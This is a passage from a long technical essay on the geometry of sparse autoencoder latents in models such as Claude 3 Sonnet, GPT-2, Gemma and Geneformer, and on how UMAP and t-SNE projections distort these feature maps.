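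The legal latents probably form their own group, but the gap on the map is only a rough guide to how far they are from the vaccine latents in decoder space.

### Inner conflict

The third neighbourhood surrounds a latent for inner conflict. This latent also comes from the smallest dictionary, and the same paper uses it in an experiment on deception. Templeton and colleagues found regions with different themes in this neighbourhood, but no clean clusters. A region about balancing trade-offs is next to one about opposing principles and legal conflict. Emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are further away.

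Anthropic's summary lists relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22" among the neighbours. Its caption calls these themes clusters, a stronger word than the paper's own account supports. A clustering algorithm run on the immunology neighbourhood might produce groups close to those described above, but in this neighbourhood the boundaries would depend heavily on the algorithm's settings.

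It is unclear why the neighbourhoods differ. Immunology has established subdivisions, and people write about organs and vaccines in quite different texts, whereas a dilemma can be moral, legal and emotional in the same sentence. The lack of clusters may reflect the concept itself, but this is a guess based on one example of each kind.

### San Francisco splits, and earthquakes appear

The Golden Gate neighbourhood contains an example of feature splitting. The smallest dictionary has one San Francisco latent there, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven more specific ones.

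These numbers are close to what one would get if the San Francisco part of the map grew in proportion to the number of live latents. The middle dictionary has about 2.7 times as many live latents as the smallest, and the largest has about 11.4 times as many. Growth in proportion to all latents, including dead ones, would have given 4 and 32. This is only one example, so it can't show that maps generally grow in proportion to live latents.

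Splitting also affects how to read closeness. The eleven latents are near one another at least partly because the autoencoder had room for eleven where a smaller one had room for one. Their closeness is therefore a weaker finding than the closeness of the latents for San Francisco and Lake Tahoe, which are different places regardless of dictionary size.

Larger dictionaries also add latents for things the smaller ones missed. In the same neighbourhood, the middle and largest dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes, but the smallest has none there. Templeton and colleagues checked that its nearest latents seem unrelated to earthquakes. On a joint map, one can tell new coverage from splitting by checking whether a broader latent from the smaller dictionary lies close by, as it would after a split.

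Rarity may explain some of the additions. The researchers looked for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept mentioned once in five million tokens would usually have a latent in the largest dictionary but not in the smallest. Earthquakes in general are mentioned more often than that, so if rarity is the explanation, the group probably covers something narrower, such as the 1906 earthquake.

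A model can have a concept that has no latent of its own, and the dictionary may still capture that concept through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of one latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state. Together they identify New York City, but a map would show them as two points, possibly far apart, with no point labelled "New York City".

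### How much the neighbourhoods prove

Chance can't explain the group of latents about the San Francisco area around the bridge latent. If a thousand of the largest dictionary's 11.7 million live latents concerned that area, a latent picked at random would be one of them only about once in 12,000 tries. In this example, at least, closeness in decoder space carries information about meaning.

It is much less clear how often this holds. Templeton and colleagues write that searching by cosine similarity "consistently surfaces features that share a related meaning or context", but their text gives only three neighbourhoods as evidence, out of more than 15 million possible ones. They chose latents that interested them, and one of them, Adam Jermyn, picked the regions of interest for the annotated pictures. Someone who already knows that a latent is about inner conflict can easily find a connection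 to many things, including logical inconsistency, indecision and civil war.

The same paper tests individual latents more rigorously than it tests neighbourhoods. To compare latents with neurons, the researchers picked 100 of each at random and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, describe them and predict their activity on new text. They also used a four-point scale to rate how well a latent's description matched the text it fired on. They report no such score for neighbours. A comparable test would pick latents at random, show a rater one true neighbour and one randomly chosen latent for each, and count how often the rater picked the neighbour as more closely related.

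The text also gives no similarity values for the three neighbourhoods, and readers cannot calculate the values expected by chance because Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size. Among 11.7 million random directions, the closest to a given latent would typically have a similarity of about 0.08 if the activations had 4,096 dimensions, or about 0.05 if they had 12,288. A similarity of 0.2 would be far above either figure but would still mean an angle of 78°. Latents that are near each other on these maps could therefore be nearly parallel or only slightly less perpendicular than the rest.

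The paper also doesn't give the UMAP settings for Claude 3 Sonnet, although Bricken and colleagues gave theirs for the one-layer model. The model's weights are not public, so outsiders can't rebuild the map with other settings to see which groups remain. This matters more for the immunology map, where the argument depends on separate groups and gaps, than for the Golden Gate Bridge map, where a ranked list of neighbours would make the same point.

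### Does the geometry explain analogies?

In its public summary, Anthropic goes further than the paper's conclusion about relatedness, saying that the arrangement of concepts corresponds at least somewhat to human ideas of similarity and that this "might be the origin of Claude's excellent ability to make analogies and metaphors". Neither the summary nor the paper reports a test of this.

Some examples on the maps are encouraging because they group ideas that a metaphor might connect. Legal immunity is in the same neighbourhood as medical immunity, and a conflict between principles is in the same neighbourhood as a conflict between feelings. But people have made these connections in writing for centuries, often with the same words, so a model that learned from their texts could end up with such an arrangement whether or not it uses the arrangement to produce its own metaphors.

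The Golden Gate Bridge is to San Francisco as the Eiffel Tower is to Paris because the two relations match, not because the four things are similar, so closeness is not quite the right property to look for in analogies. In older work on word vectors, which Bricken and colleagues cite as a precedent, researchers looked for matching relations in the differences between vectors. The step from San Francisco to its bridge should be parallel to the step from Paris to its tower. Neighbourhoods don't test whether the steps are parallel. If San Francisco were at (0, 0) on a flat page, its bridge at (1, 0), Paris at (5, 0) and its tower at (5, 1), each city's nearest neighbour would be its landmark, one unit away, but the two steps would be at right angles.

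The model might also make such an analogy without using the closeness of latents. The smallest dictionary has a latent that responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower. The model could use this shared latent to connect the two landmarks, however far apart their individual latents are.

Templeton and colleagues showed that single latents affect what the model writes. When they set the bridge latent to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. That is good evidence about one direction, but Anthropic's suggestion concerns the angles between directions. The suggestion is a reasonable but untested hypothesis, not a finding from the maps. To test it, researchers could give the model a large set of analogies, check whether it does better when the latents involved have similar or parallel directions,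 and then alter those directions inside the model to see whether its performance drops.

### Maps since 2024

Anthropic's interpretability team posts its research on the Transformer Circuits Thread. No title or one-line summary there from June 2024 to July 2026 mentions a new map of a whole dictionary, although the full posts could contain one. Much of the newer work traces the steps of a computation on a single prompt, and a method from May 2026 trains Claude to describe its internal state in ordinary language.

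The closest thing to a successor is a map of emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents concepts such as fear and joy. Each point on the map is a vector for one emotion, not an autoencoder latent. According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers listed 171 words for emotions, had the model write short stories about characters who feel each one, then fed the stories back to it and recorded its activations. They computed each emotion's vector from these activations.

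The vectors for fear and anxiety had a high cosine similarity, as did those for joy and excitement and those for sadness and grief. The researchers sorted the vectors into ten groups with k-means and drew the result with UMAP. The contents of the groups make sense, but the researchers chose the number ten in advance, so it isn't a finding. A map like this also can't reveal concepts that nobody thought to list, such as the different kinds of base64 that the 2023 map showed.

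The emotion map can be compared with an outside standard, unlike the maps of Claude 3 Sonnet. Psychologists have long described human emotions along two main dimensions, how pleasant they are and how intense, and the main directions of variation among the model's vectors roughly match these.

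## Do maps of other dictionaries show the same structure?

Researchers outside Anthropic have mapped dictionaries for language models, image models, a protein model and two models of gene activity. Most of their maps contain small groups of latents that share an obvious subject, as Anthropic's do. Large regions are harder to find, and a 2026 study of the gene-activity models saw no structure. Much of this work dates from 2024 and covers models that are now long outdated, so it is more useful as a history of findings than as a guide to current models.

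### Small groups with a common subject

Goodfire's 2024 map of Llama 3.3 70B is the closest counterpart to Anthropic's interactive map. The company trained its dictionary at an intermediate layer, on chat conversations only, and mapped the latents with UMAP. It identified groups for physics, programming, biomedical knowledge and cognitive biases, and a large, detailed group for sounds and individual characters. In another group, latents for placeholder names, citations and name prefixes lie together, although these appear in quite different kinds of text.

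Goodfire chose these groups because they looked interesting, so we can't infer from them how much of the dictionary is organised this way. The company's post leaves out the size of the dictionary and the UMAP settings. In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had deprecated the map's demo and programming interface.

Memorisation, as well as vector length, might explain the isolated points for formatting tokens. Some text, such as the model's knowledge cut-off date, appears in every chat. Goodfire suggests that the model and the autoencoder may have memorised it, which could affect how they represent it. This explanation would still apply to a map of normalised columns, where all the vectors have the same length.

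Finding groups by a fixed rule leaves less room for cherry-picking. The team that ran HDBSCAN directly on decoder matrices used published dictionaries for the layers of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, two small open models. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, one cluster consists of 17 latents for compass directions, including separate ones for "northern", "southern" and "Western". In layer 5, a cluster of eight latents covers the days of the week and the word "yesterday".

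Another cluster in layer 5 has five latents for different uses of the word "side", and a similar one covers "points" as scores, percentages and directions. These clusters are relevant to why legal and medical immunity are close together on Anthropic's map. A point in a basketball game and a percentage point have little in common apart from the word, so the shared word is the more likely reason their latents are close. The reason could be different in the middle of a much larger model.

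Most latents fell outside every cluster. HDBSCAN labelled over 90% of them as noise in every layer of Gemma-2-2B. The best result for GPT-2 Small was about 35% of latents in clusters, in layer 4, and other settings gave much lower figures for some layers. The team reported these numbers before its examples, but its two-dimensional plots leave out the noise. A plot of only the dense regions would look clumpy even if the other nine tenths of the dictionary formed an even cloud.

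The plots for nearby layers of GPT-2 Small also look alike, with layers 1 to 3 forming one set and layers 4 to 6 another. Each layer's autoencoder was trained separately, so the resemblance suggests that the groups come from the model and not from accidents of training. However, the team judged the resemblance by eye. The minimum cluster size was also only three, so running HDBSCAN on random directions would help show how many clusters arise by chance.

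In GPT-2-sized and larger models, some latents have close neighbours even before any projection. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) links decoder directions from a published dictionary for Mistral-7B, an open language model, whenever their cosine similarity is at least 0.5. Mistral-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a similarity of 0.5 is about 32 times the typical size for random directions. The links produced clusters of more than three latents. The median cluster had 1.67 times as many latents as the dimensions needed to capture 80% of its variation, as when five latents lie mostly in a three-dimensional space.

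Similar groups also appear outside language. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) maps a dictionary of 10,240 latents for the smallest version of ESM-2, which reads proteins as strings of amino acids. It uses UMAP with 15 neighbours and HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of five. One cluster concerns kinases, a family of enzymes, and three of its latents fire on slightly different parts of the site where a kinase binds other molecules. Another concerns beta barrels, a barrel-shaped protein structure. One of its latents fires almost exclusively on one type of barrel, while two others also fire on other types.

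The protein map has an advantage over maps of language models because biologists have already annotated many proteins by hand. Simon and Zou could compare latents with the Swiss-Prot database instead of relying only on labels from a language model. They also found a cluster with no matching annotations and identified it as a group for glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. However, they rescaled each latent by its largest activation and then measured straight-line distance. Unless they also set the columns to length one, latents may be close on their map partly because they fire about equally strongly.

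### Divisions of the whole dictionary

A dictionary can have small groups of latents without having large regions, and researchers have looked for large regions with different methods. In 2024, a team at OpenAI tested whether latents fall into sets that use separate parts of the activation space. If they did, one could rotate the space and reorder the latents so that each set had its own block of dimensions and was zero in all the others.

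Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) looked for such blocks using singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular axes that describe a matrix efficiently. They recorded how each latent's vector was spread over these axes, then used UMAP to arrange the latents along a line, with similar spreads next to each other. The latents formed two "fuzzily separated" sets. About 25% of them lay mostly in a subspace with 25% of the dimensions, and the other 75% lay mostly in the rest.

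Latents in the smaller set fire on a narrower range of tokens. The researchers measured this with an effective number of tokens, which equals 50 for a latent that fires equally on 50 tokens. If half of a latent's activity (measured by squared activation) is on one token and the other half is spread evenly over 100 others, the number is 20. Every latent in the smaller set scored below 100, whereas some in the larger set reached 1,000. One part of the space may therefore mainly represent particular words, and the other properties that many words share.

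A decoder map might not show this division, because Gao and colleagues used the encoder vectors. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that only decoder similarity captures relations of meaning. The smaller set also has longer encoder vectors, and Gao and colleagues say that this difference can account for much of the separation between the two sets. Normalising the columns for a decoder map removes any difference in length.

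Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) looked for large regions in decoder space itself in *The Geometry of Concepts*. Their main example is a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They called the regions "lobes" because they wanted to know whether latents that fire together also lie close together in that space, as neurons with related functions often do in a brain.

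They defined the lobes without using the decoder directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, cut the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and noted which latents fired in each block. For each pair of latents, they computed several measures of how often the two fire in the same block. The one that matched the geometry best was the phi coefficient:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁n₀m₁m₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks where both latents fire, n₁₀ the number where only the first does, n₀₁ the number where only the second does, and n₀₀ the number where neither does. The first latent fires in n₁ blocks and is silent in n₀, and m₁ and m₀ are the same counts for the second. Suppose each latent fires in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they fire together in 50 blocks, φ is (50×850 − 50×50)/90,000, or about 0.44. If they were independent, they would fire together in about 10 blocks, and φ would be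 about zero.

Li and colleagues then used spectral clustering, which divides items into a chosen number of groups, here called lobes, according to their pairwise similarities. When they chose two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. When they chose three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. The lobes occupied different areas on a plot made with t-SNE, a layout method similar in purpose to UMAP.

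Two tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on that plot. In the first, the researchers clustered the latents a second time, by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and compared the two sets of clusters. The match was 954 standard deviations better than when they shuffled the labels. In the second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction. It beat a classifier that used random directions by 74 standard deviations.

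These numbers rule out chance, but they do not measure how strong the relationship is. With thousands of latents, even a weak relationship is many standard deviations from chance. A correlation of 0.1 across 16,384 independent cases, for example, is about 13 standard deviations from zero. Spectral clustering also returns as many groups as the user requests, so the lobes need not have gaps between them. Because a block is 256 tokens long, two latents in a lobe may never fire on the same token. The lobes show that latents for code tend to point in different directions from latents for prose, but sharing a lobe is a much looser relationship than the one between the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz.

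This is probably why the same model can have highly significant lobes even though HDBSCAN labels over 90% of its latents as noise. A latent can lean slightly towards the code side of the space without having any close neighbours.

Li and colleagues also looked for analogies, where the differences between paired vectors, such as those for countries and their capitals, are parallel. Their first search, among decoder directions, found mostly noise. In the model's activations, the pattern became much clearer after they removed irrelevant directions, such as one that mainly tracked word length.

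### Families that don't separate

In image models, researchers often know in advance which groups to expect. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, contain well-studied families of detectors for curves, lines and other simple shapes. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, mapped an ordinary dictionary for one of these layers. The map had meaningful structure within families, such as among the curve detectors, but no obvious boundaries between families. Gorton describes the families as fuzzier in this layer than in a later layer of the same model.

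Gorton got much clearer groups from a group crosscoder. This kind of autoencoder receives the model's activation for an image and reconstructs the activations for 32 versions of it (16 rotations of the image and 16 of its mirror image). Gorton compared two latents by trying every rotation and reflection of one and keeping the highest cosine similarity. By this measure, a detector for curves that open to the left is nearly the same as one for curves that open upwards, though their directions could be far apart in ordinary decoder space.

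Both maps used UMAP to reduce the vectors to four dimensions and then to two. But Gorton changed both the dictionary and the distance measure, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the clearer groups. Either way, latents of the same kind are not necessarily neighbours. The two detectors both respond to curves, but they need to pass different information to later layers.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found a clearer family in DINOv2, an image model from Meta. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 latents and ranked them by their importance for several tasks. All of the top 50 for segmentation, the task of dividing an image into objects, fired along the edges of objects. These latents formed a tight cluster on a UMAP of the decoder directions. They also measured cosine similarity directly and found that the 100 most important latents for a task were more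 similar to one another than random latents were, so the cluster is not just an effect of the UMAP layout.

Across the whole dictionary, most pairs of directions were only weakly similar, but a minority were much more similar than random directions would be. A few pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Some of these have opposite meanings, such as white shirts and black shirts. A map based on cosine distance puts such pairs as far apart as possible, although a person would call them closely related. Opposite directions don't always have opposite meanings, though. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found nearly opposite pairs in which one latent seemed uninterpretable, and suspected that training had failed to find a better solution.

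Fel and colleagues also tested whether latents that fire together have similar directions, and found a correlation of only 0.28. They concluded that co-activation shapes the geometry only weakly. This may still be compatible with the lobes result. The dictionary has about 512 million pairs of latents, so a correlation of 0.28 is also far beyond chance, and both studies found a real connection that leaves most of the variation unexplained. Li and colleagues used much longer stretches of input to decide which latents fire together.

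### Two maps without structure

The clearest negative result comes from *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026). Kendiukhov studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells, and trained an autoencoder for every layer, with 4,608 latents each for Geneformer and 2,048 each for scGPT. The latents were often meaningful, and about half of those in Geneformer matched at least one entry in databases of genes and their functions. But when Kendiukhov projected the decoder directions with UMAP, using cosine distance, every map was a "structureless" cloud.

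He also grouped latents into modules by how often they fired together. Geneformer had 6 to 12 modules per layer, with themes such as cell division, metabolism and immune signalling. Decoder directions were barely more similar within a module than between modules. The difference was 0.075 standard deviations, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

Kendiukhov then drew the latents with a force-directed layout of co-activation instead, and the modules appeared as separate communities. But he drew only the links within modules, so with nothing pulling different modules together, they would have separated however they were related. The layout therefore adds no independent support for the modules, which come from the co-activation data.

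He attributes the shapeless clouds to the decoder directions being nearly perpendicular. He reports a mean pairwise cosine similarity of 0.0007 and infers that they are spread almost evenly in all directions, but the mean does not support that inference.

### Why the mean hides close neighbours

A latent in one of the Geneformer dictionaries has up to 4,607 others to compare with, and only a handful could be close neighbours. Suppose each latent has five neighbours with a similarity of 0.6, and its similarities to all the rest average zero. The mean is then

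(5 × 0.6) / 4,607 ≈ 0.00065

Kendiukhov reports almost exactly this figure. The closest of 4,607 random directions in Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1. A dictionary in which every latent has five very close neighbours can therefore have the same mean as one in which no latent has any.

Positive and negative similarities also cancel. For N directions of length one, the mean over all pairs is

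(‖d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N‖² − N) / (N(N − 1))

This depends on the directions only through the length of their sum, so the mean indicates whether the dictionary's directions tend to point the same way overall. If the dictionary consists of many tight groups that point in many different directions, they cancel in the sum and the mean is close to zero.

Kendiukhov's tables also report the mean absolute similarity, which ignores signs and is more useful. It is between 0.033 and 0.040 in Geneformer's layers and between 0.038 and 0.049 in scGPT's, compared with about 0.024 and 0.035 for random directions. The directions in both models therefore overlap more than random ones, by 40% to 70% in Geneformer, and are not spread evenly. But this doesn't establish that latents have close neighbours, because the same excess would appear if the directions had no groups and mostly used a few hundred of Geneformer's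 1,152 dimensions.

The comparison between modules has a similar weakness. A Geneformer module contains nearly 600 latents on average, so five neighbours with a similarity of 0.6 would raise a latent's average similarity to its module by only about 0.005. Averages over such large groups can reveal broad regions but tend to miss small neighbourhoods.

The Geneformer dictionaries may still have no hidden neighbourhoods. UMAP starts from each latent's nearest neighbours, so large, tight groups would probably have been visible, and their absence from the maps is reasonable evidence that they don't exist. Testing for small groups would require comparing each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour with the same measurement for random directions.

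### What might make structure visible

One possible reason the maps differ is that the dictionaries have different numbers of latents per dimension. The table orders the dictionaries by this ratio. It includes *Beyond Accuracy*, in which Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) trained classifiers to detect signs of suicidal thinking in online posts. The classifiers are based on ALBERT, a small language model.

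| Model | Latents | Dimensions | Latents per dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | 4,608 | 1,152 | 4 | No visible groups |
| scGPT | 2,048 | 512 | 4 | No visible groups |
| ALBERT classifiers | 4,096 | 768 | 5 | Two large groups; topics compact in one classifier |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 16,000 | 2,304 | 7 | Over 90% noise, but significant lobes |
| GPT-2 Small | about 24,000 | 768 | 32 | Up to about 35% of latents in clusters |
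| ESM-2 (smallest) | 10,240 | 320 | 32 | Groups for kinases and beta barrels |
| DINOv2 | 32,000 | 768 | 42 | Tight group for object edges |

Feature splitting would explain such a pattern, because a latent that has not split has no siblings to lie next to. But the table compares models that differ in almost every other way, and Anthropic's first map had clear groups with only about eight latents per dimension. A fairer test would be to train dictionaries of several sizes on Geneformer and see whether groups appear in the larger ones.

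The model's training data may matter too. Ghanadian and colleagues compared two ALBERT classifiers with the same architecture, one trained on real Reddit posts and the other on a mixture of real posts and synthetic ones that covered more topics. They trained a separate autoencoder for each classifier, with the same dictionary size. Latents for immigration, perfectionism and family issues were few and scattered on the first classifier's map, but more numerous and often in compact regions on the second's. However, a topic with more latents is more likely to look grouped on a map, and the researchers warn that UMAP's settings may affect the patterns. Some of the difference could also come from chance in training the two autoencoders.

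The evidence on how structure varies between layers is more consistent. In Gemma-2-2B, latents with similar directions are more likely to fire in the same blocks of text in layer 12 than in layer 0. The directions are also more concentrated in a few dimensions in the middle of the model than at either end. Li and colleagues report that the directions are most clustered in the middle layers too, although in the caption to their graph they describe the measure of clustering as lower there. GPT-2 Small had its largest share of clustered latents in layer 4 of 12, and InceptionV1's families were clearer in a later layer. But depth alone does not guarantee structure, since Kendiukhov mapped Geneformer and scGPT at many depths and found none.

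The autoencoder's design can also affect the result. Unlike Kendiukhov, Fel and colleagues required every decoder direction to be exactly or approximately a weighted average of real activations. Real activations tend to resemble one another, so this rule may keep the directions closer together than ordinary training would.

Some differences between maps come from the kind of structure each clustering method detects. HDBSCAN finds dense groups, but related latents can also lie in the same plane without being close together. If seven weekday latents were spaced evenly around a circle, each would have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with its neighbours and −0.90 with the two almost opposite. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses k-subspace clustering, which groups decoder directions that lie in the same low-dimensional space, even when the angles between them are wide.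 This method could find families that a density-based search labels as noise.

Filtering has the most predictable effect. Removing the noise makes any map look more clustered, and colouring only the latents for one topic draws attention to the areas where they are dense. The Geneformer and scGPT maps used neither method. Redrawing them with only the latents that HDBSCAN puts in clusters would show how much of the contrast with GPT-2 Small is due to the models and how much to how the maps were drawn.

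## How much of the picture comes from the projection?

A flat map can place a latent near some of its true neighbours, but rarely near all of them. The sizes of the groups, the gaps between them and their arrangement depend heavily on the software's settings and the points' starting positions. Nobody seems to have measured these effects for decoder directions. The best evidence comes from biology, where researchers have argued for years about maps of cells made with the same algorithms.

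### Why two dimensions are too few

A page can hold at most three points that are all the same distance from one another. If two points are one unit apart, a third point one unit from both must lie where the circles of radius one around them cross. The circles cross in only two places, which are √3 units apart, so only one of them can be used. Each further dimension allows one more point, so a space of 768 dimensions can hold 769.

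Decoder space contains large sets of nearly equidistant points, because any two perpendicular directions have a cosine distance of 1. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, worked out how badly a page has to distort such a set. Let d be the smallest distance between any two of n points on the page, and D the largest. The proof, which Chari and Pachter give in a supplement, compares two areas. Circles of radius d/2 around the points don't overlap, so the outline of the whole set must enclose an area of at least πd²(n − 2)/8. But a shape that is nowhere wider than D has an area of at most πD²/4. Together these give

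D/d ≥ √((n − 2)/2)

For 768 perpendicular directions, the right-hand side is about 19.6. All the pairs are equally far apart in decoder space, but on any map some pair must be more than 19 times as far apart as another. Chari and Pachter found over 2.5 million groups of three to eight roughly equidistant cells in data on mouse embryos. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds of group across the page in the same way.

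UMAP is designed to preserve neighbours rather than all distances, but a two-dimensional map can't preserve all neighbour relations either. For example, suppose a dictionary has one general latent and twenty specific ones. Each specific direction is 0.6 times the general direction plus 0.8 times a direction of its own, and these extra directions are perpendicular to one another and to the general one. Each specific latent then has a similarity of 0.6 with the general latent and 0.36 with every other specific latent, so the general latent is the nearest neighbour of all twenty.

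On a page, at most six points can share a nearest neighbour. If X and Y both have P as their nearest neighbour, XY is at least as long as the other two sides of the triangle XYP, so the angle at P is at least 60°, and only six such angles fit around a point. At least fourteen of the twenty specific latents must therefore have the wrong nearest neighbour on the map. Feature splitting could produce a similar arrangement when a mapmaker combines a small dictionary with a large one.

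These are worst cases, and real data may be easier to flatten. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that about 1,842 dimensions are enough to preserve the distances among any 10,000 points to within 20%. Chari and Pachter cite it to claim that 10,000 cells would require at least that many, but a particular set of points may need far fewer. Points on a flat sheet, for example, need only two. How much a map loses depends on the data, so it has to be measured.

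### What the settings change

The number of neighbours, n_neighbors, largely determines which groups become islands. For example, a family of eight latents might represent the days of the week. With the default of 15, which counts the latent itself, each latent links to the other seven in the family and to seven outside it, and those outside links connect the family to the rest of the map. With a setting of 5, all the links can stay inside the family, so it can form an island. Neither map is wrong, but the second can make the family look more separate.

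Low settings can also create islands that aren't in the data. If points are spread at random through a cube, UMAP with few neighbours draws clumps that reflect only chance variation in the sample. Chari and Pachter compared mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus, with the number of neighbours set from 5 to about 100. At some settings, certain groups of cells seemed to occur in only one condition, but at others the same cells merged into groups that both conditions shared.

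Higher settings don't guarantee that a connected object stays connected. In *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used UMAP and t-SNE to flatten a three-dimensional model of a mammoth. Both methods split connected parts of the animal into separate clusters, even though they had to remove only one dimension.

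The minimum distance, min_dist, affects only the drawing, where it changes the size of the groups and the white space between them. Some of that white space is typical of UMAP. UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE does, according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by UMAP's lead author, Leland McInnes. Increasing the attraction in t-SNE produces very similar pictures.

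The size of a group in a UMAP plot doesn't show how varied its latents are, because UMAP gives each latent its own distance scale. t-SNE has a similar problem. Bioconductor's *Chapter 5 Visualization*, part of a guide to analysing cell data, warns that t-SNE enlarges dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones.

Cosine and straight-line distance give the same neighbour lists once the columns are normalised. Without normalisation, the lists can differ, which can change the islands and everything else on the page.

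Starting positions mainly affect where the groups lie relative to one another. UMAP and t-SNE move points a little at a time and mostly pull close neighbours together, so a poor overall arrangement at the start tends to survive. Kobak and Linderman (2021) demonstrated this in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, using 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle. With random starting positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. Both produced a circle when the starting positions already reflected the overall shape of the data.

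They then tested three large sets of cells. In one, the correlation between distances in the original data and distances on the UMAP page was 0.70 with the usual spectral start and 0.41 with a random one. They also mapped random subsamples of 200,000 cells. The correlation between the cells' coordinates on these maps and on the full map was 0.94 with the spectral start and 0.24 with the random one. A reproducible map can still be inaccurate. In another of the datasets, the spectral start gave a correlation of 0.98 for coordinates but only 0.57 for distances.

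The random seed affects the sampling during the layout step, and also the starting positions if those are random. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, report that the arrangement of clusters in a standard t-SNE map often depends strongly on the seed. Fixing the seed lets other people redraw the same picture but doesn't make it more accurate. Directions on the page have no meaning, since a rotated or mirrored layout fits the graph equally well. On Anthropic's immunology map, for example, it doesn't matter that the organ latents are below and to the left of the immune-deficiency latents.

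Filtering latents, for example by removing those that HDBSCAN labels as noise, has different effects before and after the layout. Removing them from a finished layout only leaves blank areas, which widen the visible gaps. Removing them beforehand also changes the graph, because UMAP still gives each remaining latent the same number of neighbours. It replaces the removed neighbours with latents that are further away, so it may link groups that had no links before.

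Points drawn later can also hide earlier ones. On maps of handwritten digits, Chari and Pachter found clusters that appeared to contain a single digit but had others mixed in, possibly hidden underneath.

A map of several dictionaries together may also misrepresent how well they mix. Chari and Pachter used two methods to merge two sets of pancreas cells. Both methods mixed the sets to a similar degree in the full data, but on the UMAP maps one seemed to mix them well and the other hardly at all.

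This matters for Anthropic's joint maps, which people might use to judge whether a latent from a small dictionary sits among more specific latents from a larger one. The latents' neighbour lists are better evidence of this than the maps. If dictionaries of 512 and 4,096 latents were perfectly mixed, about one in nine of each latent's neighbours would come from the smaller dictionary. A much higher share for the smaller dictionary's latents would mean that they cluster together.

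Adding new latents to a finished map is even riskier. When Chari and Pachter used UMAP to place evenly spread random points on an existing map of cells, the points falsely appeared to have a structure like that of the cells.

### Neighbour recall and trustworthiness

Neighbour recall is the share of a latent's true nearest neighbours that are also among its nearest neighbours on the page. If 6 of a latent's 15 true neighbours are among the 15 latents closest to it on the page, its recall is 6/15, or 0.4. A map's recall is the average over all its latents.

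A random layout has an expected recall of k/(n − 1) for n latents and k neighbours. For 15 neighbours in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, that is about 0.0009. A recall of 0.4 is therefore more than 400 times the chance level, although the map has still lost most of the neighbours.

Recall treats every wrong neighbour alike, whether it is the 16th nearest latent in decoder space or the 16,000th. Trustworthiness takes the difference into account:

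T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

The first sum runs over all latents i, and the second over the false neighbours of i, which are the latents among its k nearest on the page but not in decoder space. r(i, j) is the rank of j among i's neighbours in decoder space, where the nearest has rank 1. T is 1 if there are no false neighbours, and the factor in front makes T equal 0 in the worst possible case.

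The latent with a recall of 0.4 has nine false neighbours. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, its worst possible penalty is 245,415. The table shows the latent's contribution to the score, on the same scale from 0 to 1, for different kinds of false neighbours.

| The nine false neighbours | Penalty | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 16 to 24 | 45 | 0.9998 |
| Ranks around 500 | about 4,400 | 0.98 |
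| Random latents | about 74,000 | 0.70 |

More than half the apparent neighbours here are too far down the list of similarities for anyone to find by reading it, even though trustworthiness is 0.98. Even a random layout scores about 0.5. For large dictionaries, trustworthiness is therefore informative only alongside recall. A companion measure, continuity, similarly penalises true neighbours that the map has moved away.

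De Bodt and colleagues measured the recall of ten neighbours on four datasets. They included principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the directions in which it varies most.

| Data | Points | UMAP | t-SNE | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain cells | 23,822 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Cells from brain organoids | 20,272 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Human genotypes | 3,450 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
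| Wikipedia paragraphs | 485,859 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

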